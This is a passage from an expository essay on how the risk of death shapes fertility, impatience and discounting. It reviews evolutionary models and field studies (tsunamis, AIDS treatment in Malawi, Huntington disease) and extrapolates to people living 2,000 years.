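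Two recent cases, the COVID-19 pandemic and Israel, leave the question open. Some commentators noted that births generally fell during the pandemic. Ellis and Kramer call the evidence unsettled and say that birth rates take about ten years to respond to deaths. But the 2009 study of Pakistan's 2005 earthquake found that births had already risen. Ellis and Kramer also cite Israel, where people live long and are well educated but have more children than people in other Western countries. They attribute this to constant reminders of death, but religion and family policy could also explain it.

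### Having children with 2,000 years to live

American parents already lose so few children that they have almost no reason to have an extra child as insurance, and longer adult lives would not change that. In countries where many children still die, people would probably want fewer children if more children survived. Across 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, falling child mortality accounted for roughly a third of the decline in births, after allowing for women's education. But parents there were responding to their children's chances of survival rather than their own.

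The risk of dying before having children has also nearly disappeared as a reason to start early. For a 20-year-old American who puts off having children for ten years, that risk is only about 1%, and removing it would hardly affect her plans. She hurries because menopause limits her fertile years. If medicine extended her life to 2,000 years but left her ovaries as they are, she would face the same deadline. If it also kept her fertile, she could wait until she had finished her training, found the right partner or seen something of the world, and many people would probably start much later.

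Natural selection might not reinforce the delay in having children. The rule for the best age to start includes the death rate of the young but not of adults. If only adults lived longer and the population were free to grow, it would grow faster, and selection would favour starting earlier. Any inherited eagerness to have children in one's twenties could therefore persist for a very long time, and a woman of 25 might feel it strongly even if she knew she had centuries left to have them.

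None of these studies shows that people want children in the first place because they expect to die. Pepper and Nettle's questionnaire did not let respondents say that they wanted none. If people who lived much longer still wanted children, the difficulty would be how many they had. Even with an average lifespan of 2,000 years, a population stays the same size only if women have about two children each. A couple who had raised two by the age of 60 could expect to live more than 1,900 more years, and might want a third in that time.

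## How much impatience the risk of death can explain

Most people would rather have a reward now than the same reward later. In 1930 the economist Irving Fisher attributed this partly to the risk of dying before the reward arrives. If that risk were the main reason, people who stopped ageing would become much more patient as soon as they understood their new prospects. But estimates of how much impatience the risk of death explains range from a fraction of one per cent to about a third, mostly because researchers measure impatience differently.

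### Adding the hazard rate to the discount rate

Suppose someone promises a woman a reward worth *R* in *t* years. If her hazard rate is a constant *h*, she has a chance of e^(−ht) of living to collect it, and if she dies first she gets nothing. Suppose she also has a pure time preference of *ρ* a year, which reduces the value of anything delayed by a factor of e^(−ρt). To her, the promise is now worth

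V = R e^(−ρt) e^(−ht) = R e^(−(ρ + h)t)

Her discount rate is therefore *ρ* + *h*. If pure time preference is 2% a year, a 40-year-old American with a hazard rate of 0.22% would discount at 2.22%, and a young forager with a hazard rate of 1.5% would discount at 3.5%.

The risk of death adds the full hazard *h* to her discount rate only if she loses the whole reward when she dies. She would lose a holiday, but her savings would go to her heirs. If she values money in her son's hands half as much as money in her own, she loses half the reward's value by dying early, so over short delays the risk adds only *h*/2 to her discount rate.

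Someone who discounted only because she might die would discount losses as steeply as gains, since she might also die before having to pay a bill or go to an unpleasant appointment. But people often discount losses less steeply, and many choose a larger loss now to get it over with. In *Why wait?*, a mathematical comparison of how several fields treat delay, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) attribute both habits to dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad. Dread has no obvious connection to how long people live.

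### Uncertain hazards and hyperbolic discounting

A constant risk of death reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each year of delay, a pattern economists call exponential discounting. In experiments, people usually discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Someone might refuse to wait a month for an extra $10, yet agree to wait 13 months instead of 12 for the same $10. Psychologists often describe such choices with a hyperbola, in which a reward R after a delay *t* is worth R/(1 + k*t*), where k is larger for more impatient people.

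In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that a constant hazard can produce a hyperbola if people do not know how large it is. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the argument. A person who considers many possible hazard rates λ should average the chance of collecting the reward over all of them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose her beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, with mean *m* and a shape *n* that is larger when she is more certain. The average is then

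G(t) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1 + mt/n)^(−n)

and her discount rate at a delay of *t* is m/(1 + mt/n). If *n* is 1, G(t) is exactly the psychologists' hyperbola, with *k* equal to *m*. As *n* grows, it approaches exponential discounting.

An example with two possible hazard rates shows why the discount rate falls. Suppose she thinks her hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19% a year, which averages 10%. She discounts a reward due tomorrow at a yearly rate of 10%. She will collect a reward due in 20 years only if she is still alive then, and if she is, her hazard rate was almost certainly 1%. She therefore discounts further delay beyond year 20 at only about 1.5% a year.

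However, uncertainty about death cannot explain the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists observe. When *n* is 1, the discount rate takes 1/*m* years to halve, or about 450 years for a mean hazard of 0.22%, whereas the rates in experiments fall within months. Uncertainty about death also would not make people change their plans. If the woman in the example survives for 20 years, she will lower her estimate of her own hazard to about 1.5%, the rate she had already used for that date when she made her plans. A man who plans to start saving next month, then puts it off again when the month comes, must have some other reason.

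Sozou's argument works better for hazards other than death, such as a debtor defaulting or a rival raiding a food store, because these risks can be large and hard to judge. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that, under his hypothesis, a delayed reward loses value only because people think it is less likely to arrive, not because they dislike waiting itself.

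### Impatience as an inherited trait

Impatience could also be inherited from ancestors who died young. To estimate how much, theorists calculate the rate at which an animal should trade present benefits for future ones to leave the most descendants. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart published such a model in 1990. Later models appeared in Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Sozou and Seymour's *Augmented discounting* (2003), and Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2008).

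| Model | What sets the discount rate | Predicted yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hansson and Stuart | Population growth | Zero to a few per cent |
| Rogers | Relatedness of parent and child, plus population growth | About 2% over long delays, 5.9% for women of 20–25 |
| Sozou and Seymour | Hazard rate, plus the rate at which fertility declines | No single figure; rises as the body ages |
| Robson and Samuelson | Hazard rate plus population growth, and more where disasters strike everyone | 1–4% for foragers, before disasters |

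Hansson and Stuart's range comes from the growth of European populations since 1500. Collins notes in *Natural selection and saving* that the top of the range assumes natural selection can change preferences quite quickly. Populations hardly grew over most of prehistory, so the same model implies a rate near zero.

Rogers considers a mother who can have a benefit now or pass it to her daughter when the daughter reaches the mother's present age. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so selection favours waiting only if the benefit at least doubles by then. Doubling over a generation of 28.9 years takes growth of ln 2/28.9, or 2.4% a year. Young women should be more impatient over short delays, because their fertility will soon decline. Rogers calculates that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit she will receive at 40 about half as much as the same benefit now.

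Death rates make almost no difference to this result. Rogers repeated the calculation for women with life expectancies at birth of 20 and 80 years, and the two curves nearly coincided. In a population that is not growing, more deaths require more births, and the extra births make surviving to a later age count for more. If Rogers is right, people inherit some impatience, but it is not an artifact of mortality. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept the basic approach but argue that the 2% figure does not follow from it, because the formula does not describe behaviour at an evolutionary equilibrium and Rogers relies on a pattern of transfers between generations that need not arise.

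Ageing matters much more in Sozou and Seymour's model. As Lu and Wang (2025) explain in *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*, the discount rate at any age is the hazard rate minus the yearly growth in reproductive output. If a woman of 38 has a hazard rate of 1.5% and her fertility is falling by 10% a year, she should discount at 11.5%. Most of that comes from declining fertility and would remain if a treatment prevented deaths but not menopause. Lu and Wang also include parental care, which peaks later than fertility and so makes patience worthwhile for longer. In their simulations, impatience fell until between 35 and 40 on average, then rose.

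Other theorists disagree about how impatience changes with age. Chu, Chien and Lee (2010), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, also predict a U-shaped curve. Kageyama (2009), in *On the intertemporal allocation of consumption, mortality and life-history strategies*, predicts that impatience is lowest at about 20, when Rogers expects it to be near its peak. The data do not clearly support any of these predictions. *Aging and Economic Preferences* pooled 125 estimates and found almost no relation between age and discounting (a correlation of −0.04), while Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, found that people over 35 became more patient as they aged. An American man's yearly risk of death rises more than 20-fold between 35 and 80, so if that risk drove these choices, older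 people should be clearly less patient.

In Robson and Samuelson's model, delaying a birth puts a woman at a reproductive disadvantage because she may die first and because other people's descendants multiply while she waits. Selection therefore favours a discount rate equal to the hazard rate plus the population's growth rate. If nothing limits the population, extra deaths raise the hazard rate and lower the growth rate by the same amount, so the favoured discount rate doesn't change. The same cancellation complicates theories of early childbearing. But where crowding limits births, growth stays at zero, so the favoured discount rate rises with the death rate.

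Even then the predicted discount rate is lower than the 12–20% found in studies of living people. Robson and Samuelson cite forager death rates of 1% a year at age ten and 4% at sixty, with population growth near zero. They suggest that disasters could explain the difference. Suppose that in ordinary years 2% of people die and the population grows by 2%, but about once in 50 years a famine kills 63% of people of every age. The population does not grow in the long run, and the average death rate, including famines, is about 3.3%. A famine kills the same share of children already born as of women who have yet to have theirs, so it does not affect the discount rate that selection favours. That rate is the sum of the death and growth rates in ordinary years, which is 4%.

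Disasters therefore raise the favoured rate from 3.3% to 4% in this example, but they could hardly raise it to 12%. For that, with 2% of people dying in ordinary years, the population would have to grow by 10% a year between famines. Some forager groups have grown by more than 2% a year, but not by anything close to 10%.

### How large a share death explains

*Stuff goes wrong, so act now* (Riis Vestergaard and Haushofer, 2017) combined a survey of impatience in 53 countries with death rates from the World Health Organization. On average, people were indifferent between receiving a payment in a year and receiving 46% of it now. This is a discount of 54%, although both that paper and *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) describe it as 46%. The average risk of death was 0.148% a year, assuming it stays constant between ages 15 and 50.

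Riis Vestergaard and Haushofer conclude that mortality accounts for 0.13% of the discounting. That matches the 0.148% annual risk of death divided by the 116% interest they say people would need to agree to wait. It is better to compare the risk with the continuous discount rate, because hazards add to that rate. The continuous rate is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78 a year, and 0.00148 is 0.19% of that. Comparing the losses in value instead, 0.148% from the risk of death and 54% in total, gives 0.27%. By any of these methods, the risk of death explains less than 0.3% of the impatience in the survey.

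One question from the same survey, which Lu and Wang also used, asked people to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Anyone who takes the smaller sum turns down almost 12% more money for waiting a month. The average risk of dying in that month was about 0.01%. People discounted future money more in countries with higher death rates (the correlation was 0.36 in absolute value), but the risk of dying before the payment arrives is far too small to explain this pattern. Poverty is a more likely reason, because it raises death rates and makes waiting harder.

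The risk of death would explain a much larger share of the discount rates that economists use for long-term saving, which are around 5% a year. Tannira and Bettencourt estimate that the annual risk of death at age 65 is roughly 1–1.6%, or between a fifth and a third of that rate. The table shows the share of three discount rates that the risk of death would explain for three groups.

| Discount rate | American aged 40 (hazard 0.22%) | Person aged 65 (hazard 1–1.6%) | Forager aged 20 (hazard 1–1.5%) |
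|---|---|---|---|
| 78%, from the 53-country survey | 0.3% | 1.3–2.1% | 1.3–1.9% |
| 12–20%, from older studies | 1–2% | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| 5%, a long-term rate | 4% | 20–32% | 20–30% |

These discount rates measure different things. Someone choosing between two payments may need cash this week, or may doubt that the researchers will pay. A long-term rate comes from people with enough money to save, and part of it reflects their expectation of being richer later, when they will need an extra dollar less, rather than impatience. In the standard economic model of saving, the return people require is the sum of two parts. The first is their time preference, including any risk of death. The second is the growth rate of their spending multiplied by a number for how quickly extra spending loses its value. If spending grows by 2% a year and that number is 1.5, rising incomes account for three of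 the five percentage points. At 65, the risk of death would then explain between half and four-fifths of the remaining two.

How much impatience the risk of death can explain also depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a 40-year-old man discounts hyperbolically and values a payment due in one year at 46% of its full amount. Extended to 30 years, the same curve implies an annual discount rate of about 3.2%, while his annual hazard rate at 70 will be about 2.2%. The comparison is rough because no experiment has followed such a curve for 30 years, but it suggests that the risk of death could explain much of people's indifference to the distant future and almost none of their impatience to be paid this month.

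### Missing payments, the cost of waiting and bare subsistence

Many rewards fail to arrive for reasons other than the death of the person waiting for them. In their surveys in Kenya, Riis Vestergaard and Haushofer typically cannot find 10–15% of respondents a year later, even though they pay people to take part. If promises failed at that rate, the risk would be about 70 to 100 times the average risk of death in the 53 countries. People also forget to claim rewards. When Kenyans could earn half a day's wage by sending a text message on a set date, about half forgot if the date was a month away. They preferred to send the message sooner because they knew they might forget.

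Waiting can leave people worse off even when a reward is certain. Mell, Baumard and André modelled people who can use what they earn either to have children or to build up capital, which includes their own bodies as well as tools and shelter. Capital makes them more productive or safer, so anyone who waits for a resource loses what it would have produced in the meantime. For example, a tailor who needs $200 for a sewing machine that would bring in $15 a month loses $180 of income if she gets the money a year late. She should therefore take $200 now over anything less than $380 in a year, even if she had 2,000 years to live.

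A tailor who already owned three machines might earn only $1 a month from a fourth, and so would lose little by waiting. For the same reason, Mell and colleagues expect people to become more patient as they accumulate capital, and poor people to be less patient than rich ones. Less obviously, they also predict that people will be patient where investment can do little to improve their lives, because they too lose little by waiting. They therefore think that poverty makes people impatient because poor people start with little and have much to gain quickly.

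Death still has an indirect role in this model. If the risk of death is constant and capital affects only productivity, people should keep building capital until the annual return on another unit falls to their hazard rate. Lowering the hazard rate from 2% to 0.05% would therefore lower the return at which they stop from 2% to 0.05%. Longer lives could make people more patient by giving them reason to accumulate more capital, but only after they had spent years accumulating it.

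People close to subsistence have another reason not to wait, because they cannot safely spend less now. Tannira and Bettencourt use a formula in which only spending above a minimum *c̄* brings any benefit. To accept spending that grows by a rate *g*, a person with current spending *c* needs a return of

time preference + η g c/(c − c̄)

where η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Let η be 1, growth 2%, time preference 2% and the minimum $10 a day. Someone who spends $100 a day needs a return of about 4.2%, while someone who spends $11 needs 24%. A researcher who ignored the minimum would conclude that the poorer person was far less patient, although both have the same time preference.

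### Slow growth and fast discounting look the same

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce all these cases to one rule. A person should wait while the reward's growth rate is higher than the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two rates are equal. Risk of death raises the discount rate, while poor prospects lower the reward's growth rate. The decision depends only on the difference between the two rates, so an observer who sees someone collect early can't tell whether the cause is risk of death or poor prospects.

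In two hypothetical forests, the trees' growth rate falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, every 20 years. The trees in the first forest start by gaining 10% in value a year, and their owner discounts at 5%, so she should fell them after 20 × ln(10/5) years, or about 14. The trees in the second start at 5% a year, and their owner discounts at 2.5%, so he should also fell them after about 14 years. An observer who assumed that both forests started at 10% would conclude that both owners discounted at 5%, and would overestimate the second owner's impatience by a factor of two. Anyone who infers values from choices, including a designer of AI systems, can make this mistake.

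The same reasoning applies to retirement. Tannira and Bettencourt model four groups of workers with different wage curves and assume that all of them discount the future only for the risk of death. The wages of more educated workers keep rising until later in life, so these workers should retire later, even though they are no more patient than the others. The calculated retirement ages fall between 62 and 67, close to those in the United States.

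Tannira and Bettencourt got that result only by setting the hazard rate at age 65 to about 0.7%, below the 1–1.6% in actual life tables. With the higher figures, their workers would retire roughly two to five years earlier. Even so, the risk of death alone comes close to predicting when people stop work, but it explains almost nothing about a choice between payments a month apart. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters vary the growth of rewards separately from the hazards to measure the effect of each.

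### Patience without ageing

If medicine ended ageing and held everyone's risk of death at 0.05% a year, anyone who believed the news would have reason to stop discounting future rewards for the risk that medicine had removed. For rewards in the near future, that would lower the discount rate by about 0.2 percentage points at age 40, by 1–1.5 points at 65 and by about five points for an 80-year-old man. This calculation doesn't show whether people actually respond to news about their life expectancy.

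Without ageing, rewards in the distant future would gain far more value than those in the near future. An American man of 40 now has about a 55% chance of reaching 80, and without ageing he would have a 98% chance. Something he could enjoy only at 80 would be worth nearly 80% more to him today, while his chance of collecting a payment next year would rise only from 99.8% to 99.95%. In Tannira and Bettencourt's retirement model, the same fall in the hazard rate would raise the retirement age from the sixties to between 93 and 102. The retirement age would rise no further because the model's wage curves flatten out, as they would if people learned nothing new after middle age.

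Inherited impatience would remain after ageing ended. The evolutionary models suggest that it might be between zero and 4% a year, leaving aside the effects of declining fertility. Only some of these models make the rate depend on past death rates, and Rogers's does not. Even a small inherited rate would matter a great deal over a long life. At 2% a year, a reward 100 years away is worth 14% as much as the same reward today, whereas a 0.05% annual risk of death alone would leave it worth 95%.

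With no pure time preference, the bookkeeper considering ten years of training as a violin maker needed violin making to be worth a third more than bookkeeping if she had 40 years left, and half a percent more if she had 2,000. With an inherited time preference of 2%, she would need it to be worth 49% more with 40 years left and 23% more with 2,000. With 2,000 years left, she would be more willing to retrain than she is now, but she would give so little weight to most of those years that she would plan much as if she had about 50.

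## What people do when their life expectancy changes

In theory, the bookkeeper should be more willing to retrain if she has more years ahead of her. Whether real people respond this way is hard to test because researchers can't assign extra decades of life at random. They have to compare people who already live with different death rates, or find events that changed life expectancy for some people but not for their neighbours. The usual difficulty is that people who live longer also tend to have more money, more schooling and better health.

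### Comparing countries and ages

Adam Bulley and Gillian Pepper found that in countries with lower life expectancy, a higher share of people chose an immediate reward over a larger, later one. They measured this choice with a single question and compared national figures, which can mislead about individuals. For example, the people who chose the immediate reward in a country with low life expectancy might be mostly 20-year-olds, who are less likely to die soon than their parents who chose to wait.

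Lee, DeBruine and Jones (2018), in *Individual-specific mortality is associated with how individuals evaluate future discounting decisions*, tried to solve both problems. Between 2006 and 2017, 13,429 volunteers from 54 countries answered nine hypothetical questions on the researchers' website about whether to wait for a larger sum. The least tempting delayed offer was $35 in 186 days instead of $34 tomorrow, and the most tempting was $30 in a week instead of $11 tomorrow. Where national life expectancy was one standard deviation higher, people had about twice the odds of choosing the later sum. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either sum would then have a 68% chance of waiting. That figure was only 57% when the researchers instead used the life expectancy of people of the volunteer's own age, sex and country.

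Both results adjust for gross domestic product, but this is a weak control. Lee and colleagues describe it as the total value of what a country produces, which is a poor measure of how rich people are unless it is divided by population. Even output per person would not show whether a particular volunteer was short of money. The volunteers were also 25 years old on average and had time to answer unpaid questions online, so those from poor countries were probably not typical of the people around them.

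As in the 53-country survey, the risk of dying before the payment arrived is far too small to explain the choices. The gap between long-lived and short-lived countries was also widest when the later reward was relatively large and the delay short. If the risk of death were the cause, the gap should be widest at the longest delays, because that risk builds up with time. However, few people anywhere will wait six months for an extra dollar, so countries have little room to differ on that question. Growing up around early deaths might still make people impatient in general, but so might growing up poor.

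National life expectancy also doesn't explain most of the variation in patience. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) surveyed representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that preferences varied more within countries than between them.

The risk of dying rises steeply with age, so comparing people of different ages within one country avoids some of these problems. Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, tested 242 Chinese adults aged 18 to 69 and found a U-shaped pattern, with the least impatience in middle age. Older people in poor physical health felt older and were more impatient. This could be a response to having little time left, although participants' ratings of how open and full of opportunity their future seemed did not account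 for the pattern. Generations also differ in other ways, since a Chinese person of 65 grew up in a far poorer country than one of 20. Pooled studies from many countries show almost no relation between age and discounting.

### Two centuries of longer lives

Life expectancy in Sweden has roughly doubled since 1800, and some scholars think people also became more patient over the long run. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that returns on English land and loans fell from 10% or more in the Middle Ages to 4–5% by about 1800. He took this as a sign of growing patience, because patient people will lend at lower rates. But the fall came before lives grew much longer, so longer lives can hardly have caused it. Clark's explanation was that rich and patient families had more surviving children, who took after their parents.

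After 1800 lives did get longer, but interest rates became harder to interpret. A Finnish man of 40 in the late 18th century had about a 1.6% chance of dying within a year, compared with 0.2% for an American of 40 today. That difference alone should lower the return people demand on their savings by 1.4 percentage points. But incomes also began to grow, and in the standard model of saving, growth of 2% a year can easily add three points to that return. Interest rates could therefore have risen while people became more patient. Nobody ran discounting experiments in 1800, so there is no direct measurement of how patient people were then.

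Families kept their children at school for longer as death rates fell, but they had other reasons to do so. Richer parents could manage without a child's wages, employers paid more for literacy, and governments made school compulsory. Patience may also lengthen lives, since patient people are less likely to smoke and more likely to save money that could later pay for a doctor.

Comparing only people with the same income and schooling can hide a real effect of life expectancy. If longer lives lead people to stay in school, and school makes them more patient, this comparison misses part of what longer lives did. Ignoring schooling can also mislead. If a government built schools and clinics in the same decade, and only the schools made people more patient, a researcher who ignored schooling would wrongly attribute the change to longer lives. National figures on patience, schooling and survival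 could look the same in both cases, so researchers need an event that changed life expectancy without directly changing anything else that affects patience.

### Tsunamis, droughts and a pandemic

Exposure to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami seems to have made Sri Lankan wage workers more patient, Michael Callen found in *Catastrophes and time preference* (2015). If a close encounter with death makes people doubt that they have long to live, survivors should instead want their money sooner. Which villages a tsunami destroys depends largely on geography, so survivors and their neighbours should otherwise be fairly similar. Callen considered whether patient people had been more exposed to begin with, whether migration had changed who was left, and whether changes in the local economy had affected people's answers. None of these explained the result, and Callen concluded that the preference itself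 had changed.

Other researchers found that Thai victims of the same tsunami were slightly more impatient. *Calamity, Aid and Indirect Reciprocity* (Becchetti, Castriota and Conzo, 2012) notes the conflict in its study of altruism among Sri Lankan microfinance borrowers, and links the Thai result to greater uncertainty about the future.

One reason for the conflict may be that a tsunami barely changes its survivors' life expectancy. A fisherman who survived had about the same chance of dying in 2006 as in 2003. But he might have lost relatives, a house and a boat, and then received aid, and any of these could change how he chose between two payments. The effects of a disaster may also fade quickly. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion Over Five Years After a Major Natural Disaster*, Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas found that people directly exposed to the tsunami became more willing to take risks,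 but the difference did not last.

*Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences* (Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak, 2025) matched rainfall records to surveys that followed the same Indonesians over time. It found that each additional year of low rainfall where people lived made them more likely to be impatient and averse to risk. Drought ruins harvests long before it kills anyone, so lost income is a likelier cause than a shorter life expectancy.

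Losing income doesn't necessarily change people's preferences either. Dean and Sautmann (2020) found in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* that when people in Mali were asked to choose between money now and more money later, their answers varied with their savings and recent financial shocks. They argue that such experiments may reveal more about who is short of cash and cannot borrow than about who is patient. A farmer with hungry children may take $10 today over $15 next month, but wait for the $15 after a good harvest.

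Measured patience can change from one day to the next. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) collected daily answers from 2,266 people in 2020 and found that patience moved with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospital admissions. A single day's admissions hardly affect how long a person can expect to live, so worry is a more plausible cause than a revised life expectancy. Even if Callen's finding is right about Sri Lanka, it may therefore be weak evidence of how people would respond to longer lives.

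### AIDS treatment in Malawi

AIDS drugs changed life expectancy much more directly. Malawi began to offer free antiretroviral treatment in 2004, and by 2008 the drugs had reached clinics near the villages covered by a long-running household survey. Estimates based on United Nations figures suggest that ending AIDS deaths would add 12.7 years to Malawian life expectancy. Most of the gain comes from preventing deaths among working-age adults, which makes Malawi a more relevant case than places where people lived longer on average because fewer infants died.

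Baranov and Kohler's *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* uses surveys from 2006, 2008 and 2010 to compare people who lived near one of these clinics with people who lived further away. Most Malawians in the area walk or cycle on dirt roads, so a few kilometres make a real difference to whether someone can get treatment every month. If savings rose more near the clinics than far from them after the drugs arrived, the drugs are a plausible cause. The table gives the paper's estimates for someone living about 3 km from a clinic instead of the average 9 km.

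| Outcome | Estimated effect of living about 6 km closer |
|---|---|
| Has any savings (20% did in 2006) | Up 7 percentage points in 2008 and 10 in 2010 |
| Spending on each child's education | Up $2.50 |
| Children's schooling | Up 0.3 years |
| How long people expected to live | Up 6 years |
| Earnings, and spending on clothes, seed or fertiliser | No clear change |

These are large effects in a place where people earned an average of $81 a year. They were about as large among people without HIV, who had no immediate use for the drugs but knew they might be infected later. So people probably did not save more simply because treatment had made them well enough to work. Having fewer sick relatives to look after did not explain the results either. Baranov and Kohler attribute the results to less fear of dying. Before the drugs came, respondents on average put their chance of dying within five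 years at 39%, although life tables gave about 10% for people aged 35 to 40.

The comparison has weaknesses. People near the clinics were more likely to own a mobile phone or a metal roof in 2006, which suggests that they were already a little better off. They were also more afraid of dying at the start, so some of their later optimism might have been a return to normal. The results held after adjustment for both differences. It is harder to rule out that savings were already rising faster near the clinics, because the survey has no data on savings from before 2006. Baranov and Kohler estimated earlier savings from earnings and other records and found no sign of this. They also accept that relief from the stress of AIDS may have improved people's mental health, which could have led them to save and invest more even if they were not planning for extra years.

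These results could have occurred without any change in what people wanted. A mother who has always wanted her daughter to do well has more reason to pay school fees if both of them are likely to be alive in 20 years. The effect on saving is harder to predict, as with the man with the heart condition. People who expect to live longer may also save more to pay for investments that no bank will finance, or less because they no longer need money for a funeral. In Malawi they saved more. If Baranov and Kohler are right about the reason, some of the earlier failure to save was an artifact of what people believed about their mortality. Baranov and Kohler did not measure discount rates, so it is unknown whether people also became more patient.

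### The Huntington mutation

Genetic inheritance comes closer to assigning lifespans at random. Huntington disease is a fatal disorder of the nervous system that usually appears in middle age. A child with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, regardless of the family's money or attitude to school. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk, only some of whom turned out to have the mutation.

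People with the mutation completed less education and less job training. Oster and colleagues estimated the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy at about 1.0, meaning that attendance changes by about the same percentage as life expectancy. If 60% of a group would go to college when they expected to live to 80, about 45% would go if they expected to live only to 60, since both figures fall by a quarter. An earlier version of the study gave an elasticity of 0.4 for completing college. With that elasticity, the same drop in life expectancy would lower a completion rate of 60% only to 54%.

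The main doubt is whether people left college because of the illness itself rather than their shorter life expectancy. Huntington disease can affect mood and concentration years before a doctor diagnoses it, so some people may have left because studying had become difficult. It also disables people well before it kills them, so a student who expects to be too ill to work at 45 has little to gain from long training, even if she lives to 60. Medicine that lengthened healthy life would remove both problems, but the second would remain if medicine only postponed death.

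As in Malawi, the simplest explanation is a change of plan. A ten-year medical degree makes little sense for someone who may have to stop work soon afterwards, even if she would have liked to be a doctor. But learning that she will become ill might also make her stop caring about a career. Enrolment in short courses could help to distinguish these explanations. If carriers are as likely as other people to take training that benefits them within a year, they probably still want careers and have given up only the slow routes to them. If they avoid short courses too, while they are still well, their goals may have changed.

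### Telling people their chances of survival

A randomised trial should settle what observational studies cannot, provided that it changes what people believe about their own lives. The trial in Malawi that showed older adults videos about rising life expectancy did not change those beliefs. Ciancio and colleagues randomised whole villages, so that neighbours could not pass the news to the control group, and followed 1,481 people for a year. They measured beliefs by asking each person to put up to ten peanuts on a plate to show how likely an event was.

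At the start, participants gave themselves a 67% chance of living another five years and gave a healthy person of the same age and sex a 70% chance. A year later, people who had seen the videos rated the healthy person's chances about four percentage points higher than the control group did, but rated their own no higher. The trial's public registry entry, *The Benefits of Knowledge*, lists people's estimates of their own risk of dying among the main outcomes, so the researchers had planned to look for an effect on these estimates and did not find one.

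Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people know too much about their own health and habits for general statistics to sway them, and that traditional beliefs also play a part. Participants did have some knowledge of their own chances, since those who had given themselves worse odds in 2010 were less likely to be alive in 2017. People whose beliefs had been furthest from the truth did not revise them more than others, which suggests that the exact figures mattered less than the stories in the videos.

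The participants nevertheless took fewer sexual risks and, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020), invested more in farming. A follow-up, *Mortality risk information and health seeking behavior during an epidemic*, links the videos to greater uptake of COVID-19 vaccines and stresses that the interviewers took time to build rapport with the people they visited. Participants may simply have come to trust health workers more. The extra investment in farming is harder to explain. Perhaps they expected their spouses and children to live longer, or the videos, which also mentioned better access to food, made them more hopeful in general.

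In the trial, people invested more after good news about survival without expecting to live longer themselves. This complicates the study of AIDS drugs, because greater investment alone doesn't show that people expect longer lives. Baranov and Kohler's respondents did become less afraid of dying, which strengthens their case, but some of the extra saving and schooling could have come from the same general hopefulness.

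### From ten extra years to 2,000

Extending these estimates in a straight line would be a mistake. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each additional year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points and a child's schooling by 0.1 years. If the bookkeeper's remaining life went from 40 years to 2,000, she would have to save almost four times her income, which is impossible. A child who gained as many years would spend 196 more years at school, which is less absurd than it sounds because it would be about a tenth of such a life. The Huntington estimate also soon stops being usable. If 60% of people go to college now, an elasticity of 1.0 would mean that everyone went once lives were two-thirds longer, and it could not predict anything for lives longer than that.

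How quickly the effect levels off depends on how much people value the distant future. Suppose a course would raise someone's income by $1,000 a year for the rest of her life. The table shows what the raise is worth to her today at different lifespans and discount rates, ignoring uncertainty about when she will die.

| Discount rate apart from risk of death | 40 years left | 50 years left | 2,000 years left |
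|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 2% | $27,500 | $31,600 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $17,300 | $18,400 | $20,000 |

Ten extra years make the course worth 25% more to someone who does not discount, 15% more to someone who discounts at 2%, and 6% more to someone who discounts at 5%. An ordinary survey could miss differences this small. With 2,000 years left, the course is worth 50 times as much to the person who does not discount, but only 16% more to the person who discounts at 5%. Two people who responded almost identically to an extra decade could therefore respond very differently to an extra 2,000 years.

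At a discount rate of 2%, though, evidence from the first few decades would be quite informative. Going from 40 years to 100 would produce about 70% of the gain in the course's value, and the remaining 1,900 years would add the other 30%. Without discounting, the same 60 years would produce 3% of the gain. Predictions about lives lasting centuries therefore depend on pure time preference, which neither the study of AIDS drugs nor the Huntington study measured.

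No population of adults has gained 60 years of life expectancy. A 40-year-old American can expect only about 16 more years than a Finnish man of that age could in the late 18th century, and still grows old. The extra years come mostly after 65, when many people have stopped work and few start a new trade, whereas people who stopped ageing could use theirs for anything a 30-year-old can do. The studies in Malawi and of Huntington disease avoid part of this problem because they concern deaths in the prime of life. They give reason to expect that people with more healthy years ahead would train for longer. But they compare ordinary lifespans with shortened ones. People in both groups had seen parents or neighbours live to 70 and knew roughly what such a life involved, and nobody has seen how a person plans at 300.

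## Risk-taking in short lives and long ones

If the bookkeeper died in a crash on the way to work, she would lose about 40 years of life. If she had 2,000 years left, she would lose 50 times as much, which seems a good reason to stop riding her motorcycle. Some of the risks people accept today could therefore be mortality artifacts. Biologists who study animals and public health researchers have both developed theories that suggest this. But how much more careful people would become depends on how much they care about distant years.

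### Animals with more to lose

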